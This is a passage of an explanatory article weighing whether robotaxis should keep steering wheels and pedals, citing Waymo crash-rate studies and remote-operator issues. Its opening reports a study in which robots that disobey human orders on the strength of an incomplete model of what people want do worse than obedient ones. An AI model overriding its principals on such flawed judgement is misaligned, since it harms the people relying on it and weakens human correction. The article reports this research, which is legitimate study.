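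The proof depends on the robot having a correct model of what matters to the person. When Milli and colleagues removed some relevant factors from the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant factors did less harm, because it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still eventually did better than one that always obeyed. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 is a real example of a missing factor, since its software pulled the car over without accounting for the person underneath.

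The paper suggests a way to detect such a gap. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it calculates whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If its model includes everything relevant, its choice should nearly always agree with the order. Frequent disagreement suggests something is missing, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

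That advice needs adapting for robotaxis. Both papers concern uncertainty about what a person wants, while a car and its remote operator usually have the same goal but differ over a fact, such as whether a bus's stop arm is out. The same mathematics can apply if the operator judges the fact more accurately than the car does, but an operator looking at a poor picture may judge it less accurately. Erring on the side of obedience therefore suits an order to stop in a safe place better than an order to go, as in the school bus case.

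### Driverless and human crash rates

Crash rates give a rough idea of how large p is on real roads, though they count only the errors that end in a crash and include crashes that other people caused. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nearly all the useful evidence concerns Waymo.

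The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a human driver and compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with human rates from police records and state mileage figures. Waymo staff wrote it, and the company says a later independent study confirmed its peer-reviewed results.

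That independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and had not yet passed peer review when it appeared in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas, from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor bumps, so the researchers read every report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

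| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Too few to tell |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to tell |

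The overall reduction is too large to be chance (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had just two Waymo crashes. The absence of deaths is weak evidence so far, because human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and a roughly one-in-three chance of having none.

Several features of the data could make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of the cars in its 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. About half of its crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report also involves judgement, although Teoh and colleagues think their method was conservative.

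The IIHS study excludes freeways, where Waymo later had trouble with closed lanes, and it ends in 2024. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance the study covered. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that a study of collisions leaves out other dangers, such as passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles.

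The comparison tests cars without drivers, but its main limitation for the question of onboard controls is that every car in Waymo's fleet kept its steering wheel and pedals. It still offers indirect evidence about moving cars, since nobody was in the driver's seat before any of these crashes. Removing a wheel that nobody touches should not change how well the ADS drives. Removing it could change how long a stuck car stays in the road, which crash rates do not measure.

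### The best case for removal

A passenger is a worse backup than the safety driver in Tempe, who had training and was paid to watch. People in a robotaxi read, sleep, talk or drink, and some are children. Their chance of correcting an error in time is probably very low, and with a working steering wheel they could cause an error at any point in the trip. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Funk and O'Neil that the technology offers the promise of never driving distracted or drunk. A working wheel would partly undo that benefit by letting distracted or drunk passengers steer.

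The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes, or about once in 5 million miles. If passengers with a working wheel could prevent half of these, a generous assumption because so many of the cars are empty, the wheel would prevent one crash every 10 million miles. At the misuse rate invented earlier, one trip in 100,000, and an assumed average trip of 5 miles, passengers would misuse the wheel once every 500,000 miles, or 20 times in 10 million miles. If more than one misuse in 20 ended in a comparable crash, the wheel would cause more crashes than it prevented.

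Removing onboard controls may also improve the engineering. Uber could hold back its car's emergency braking because it assumed somebody would take over. Designers of a car without a steering wheel cannot assume that the people inside will do so, so they have to build braking and a fallback that work without their help. This reasoning offers hope but is not evidence, since a company could come to rely on its remote staff in the same way.

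### The best case for keeping controls

The case for a human override is strongest once a car has stopped in the wrong place. If the car is blocking an ambulance, staying there is almost certainly wrong. A police officer standing beside it can see the whole scene, has time to think and will drive at walking pace. In the override test, p and d are therefore high, while f and H2 are low.

Engineers also cannot predict everything that will strand a car. Koopman expects robotaxis to need human help for the foreseeable future, because machine learning can still fail in rare situations outside its training. Morrison himself mentioned cars that stop in the middle of the road or struggle to get out of a parking lot. Remote staff can resolve many such cases but not all. After the San Francisco blackout, people had to manually retrieve more than 60 Waymo cars, which had steering wheels.

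A lockout addresses much of the concern about drunk or careless passengers while still letting a verified officer drive the car away. The equipment still costs money and takes up space, and someone could defeat the lock. A low-speed joystick with its own power supply might provide most of the benefit at a lower cost.

### The facts that would decide between them

The arguments for removing and for keeping controls can both be right, because the first mostly concerns a moving car with passengers inside and the second mostly concerns a stopped car with a trained person beside it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a locked control for low-speed use is worth its cost, which depends on facts that companies could measure.

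The most useful measure would be how long stuck cars block a road, per million miles, in fleets with and without controls. If Zoox's staff can clear their vehicles remotely as fast as an officer can drive a Waymo away, there is little reason to require a wheel. If many of those vehicles wait for a tow truck, the case for a local control becomes strong, particularly if the delays are longest in disasters. Companies would also need to report how often passengers try to use the controls in cars that have them, how often a lockout fails, and how often remote staff correct the ADS or wrongly overrule it. The data on remote staff would provide measured values for d and f.

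Tesla is in the best position to compare cars with and without onboard controls, because it runs the Model Y with a wheel and the Cybercab without one. If both cars use similar software and the same remote staff, differences in how quickly people recover them in the same city would be better evidence about onboard controls than any comparison between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla would have to publish the mileage, the number of stops and the length of each one. Zoox must already report inappropriate stops to NHTSA, so the regulator may be able to answer part of the question before the public can.
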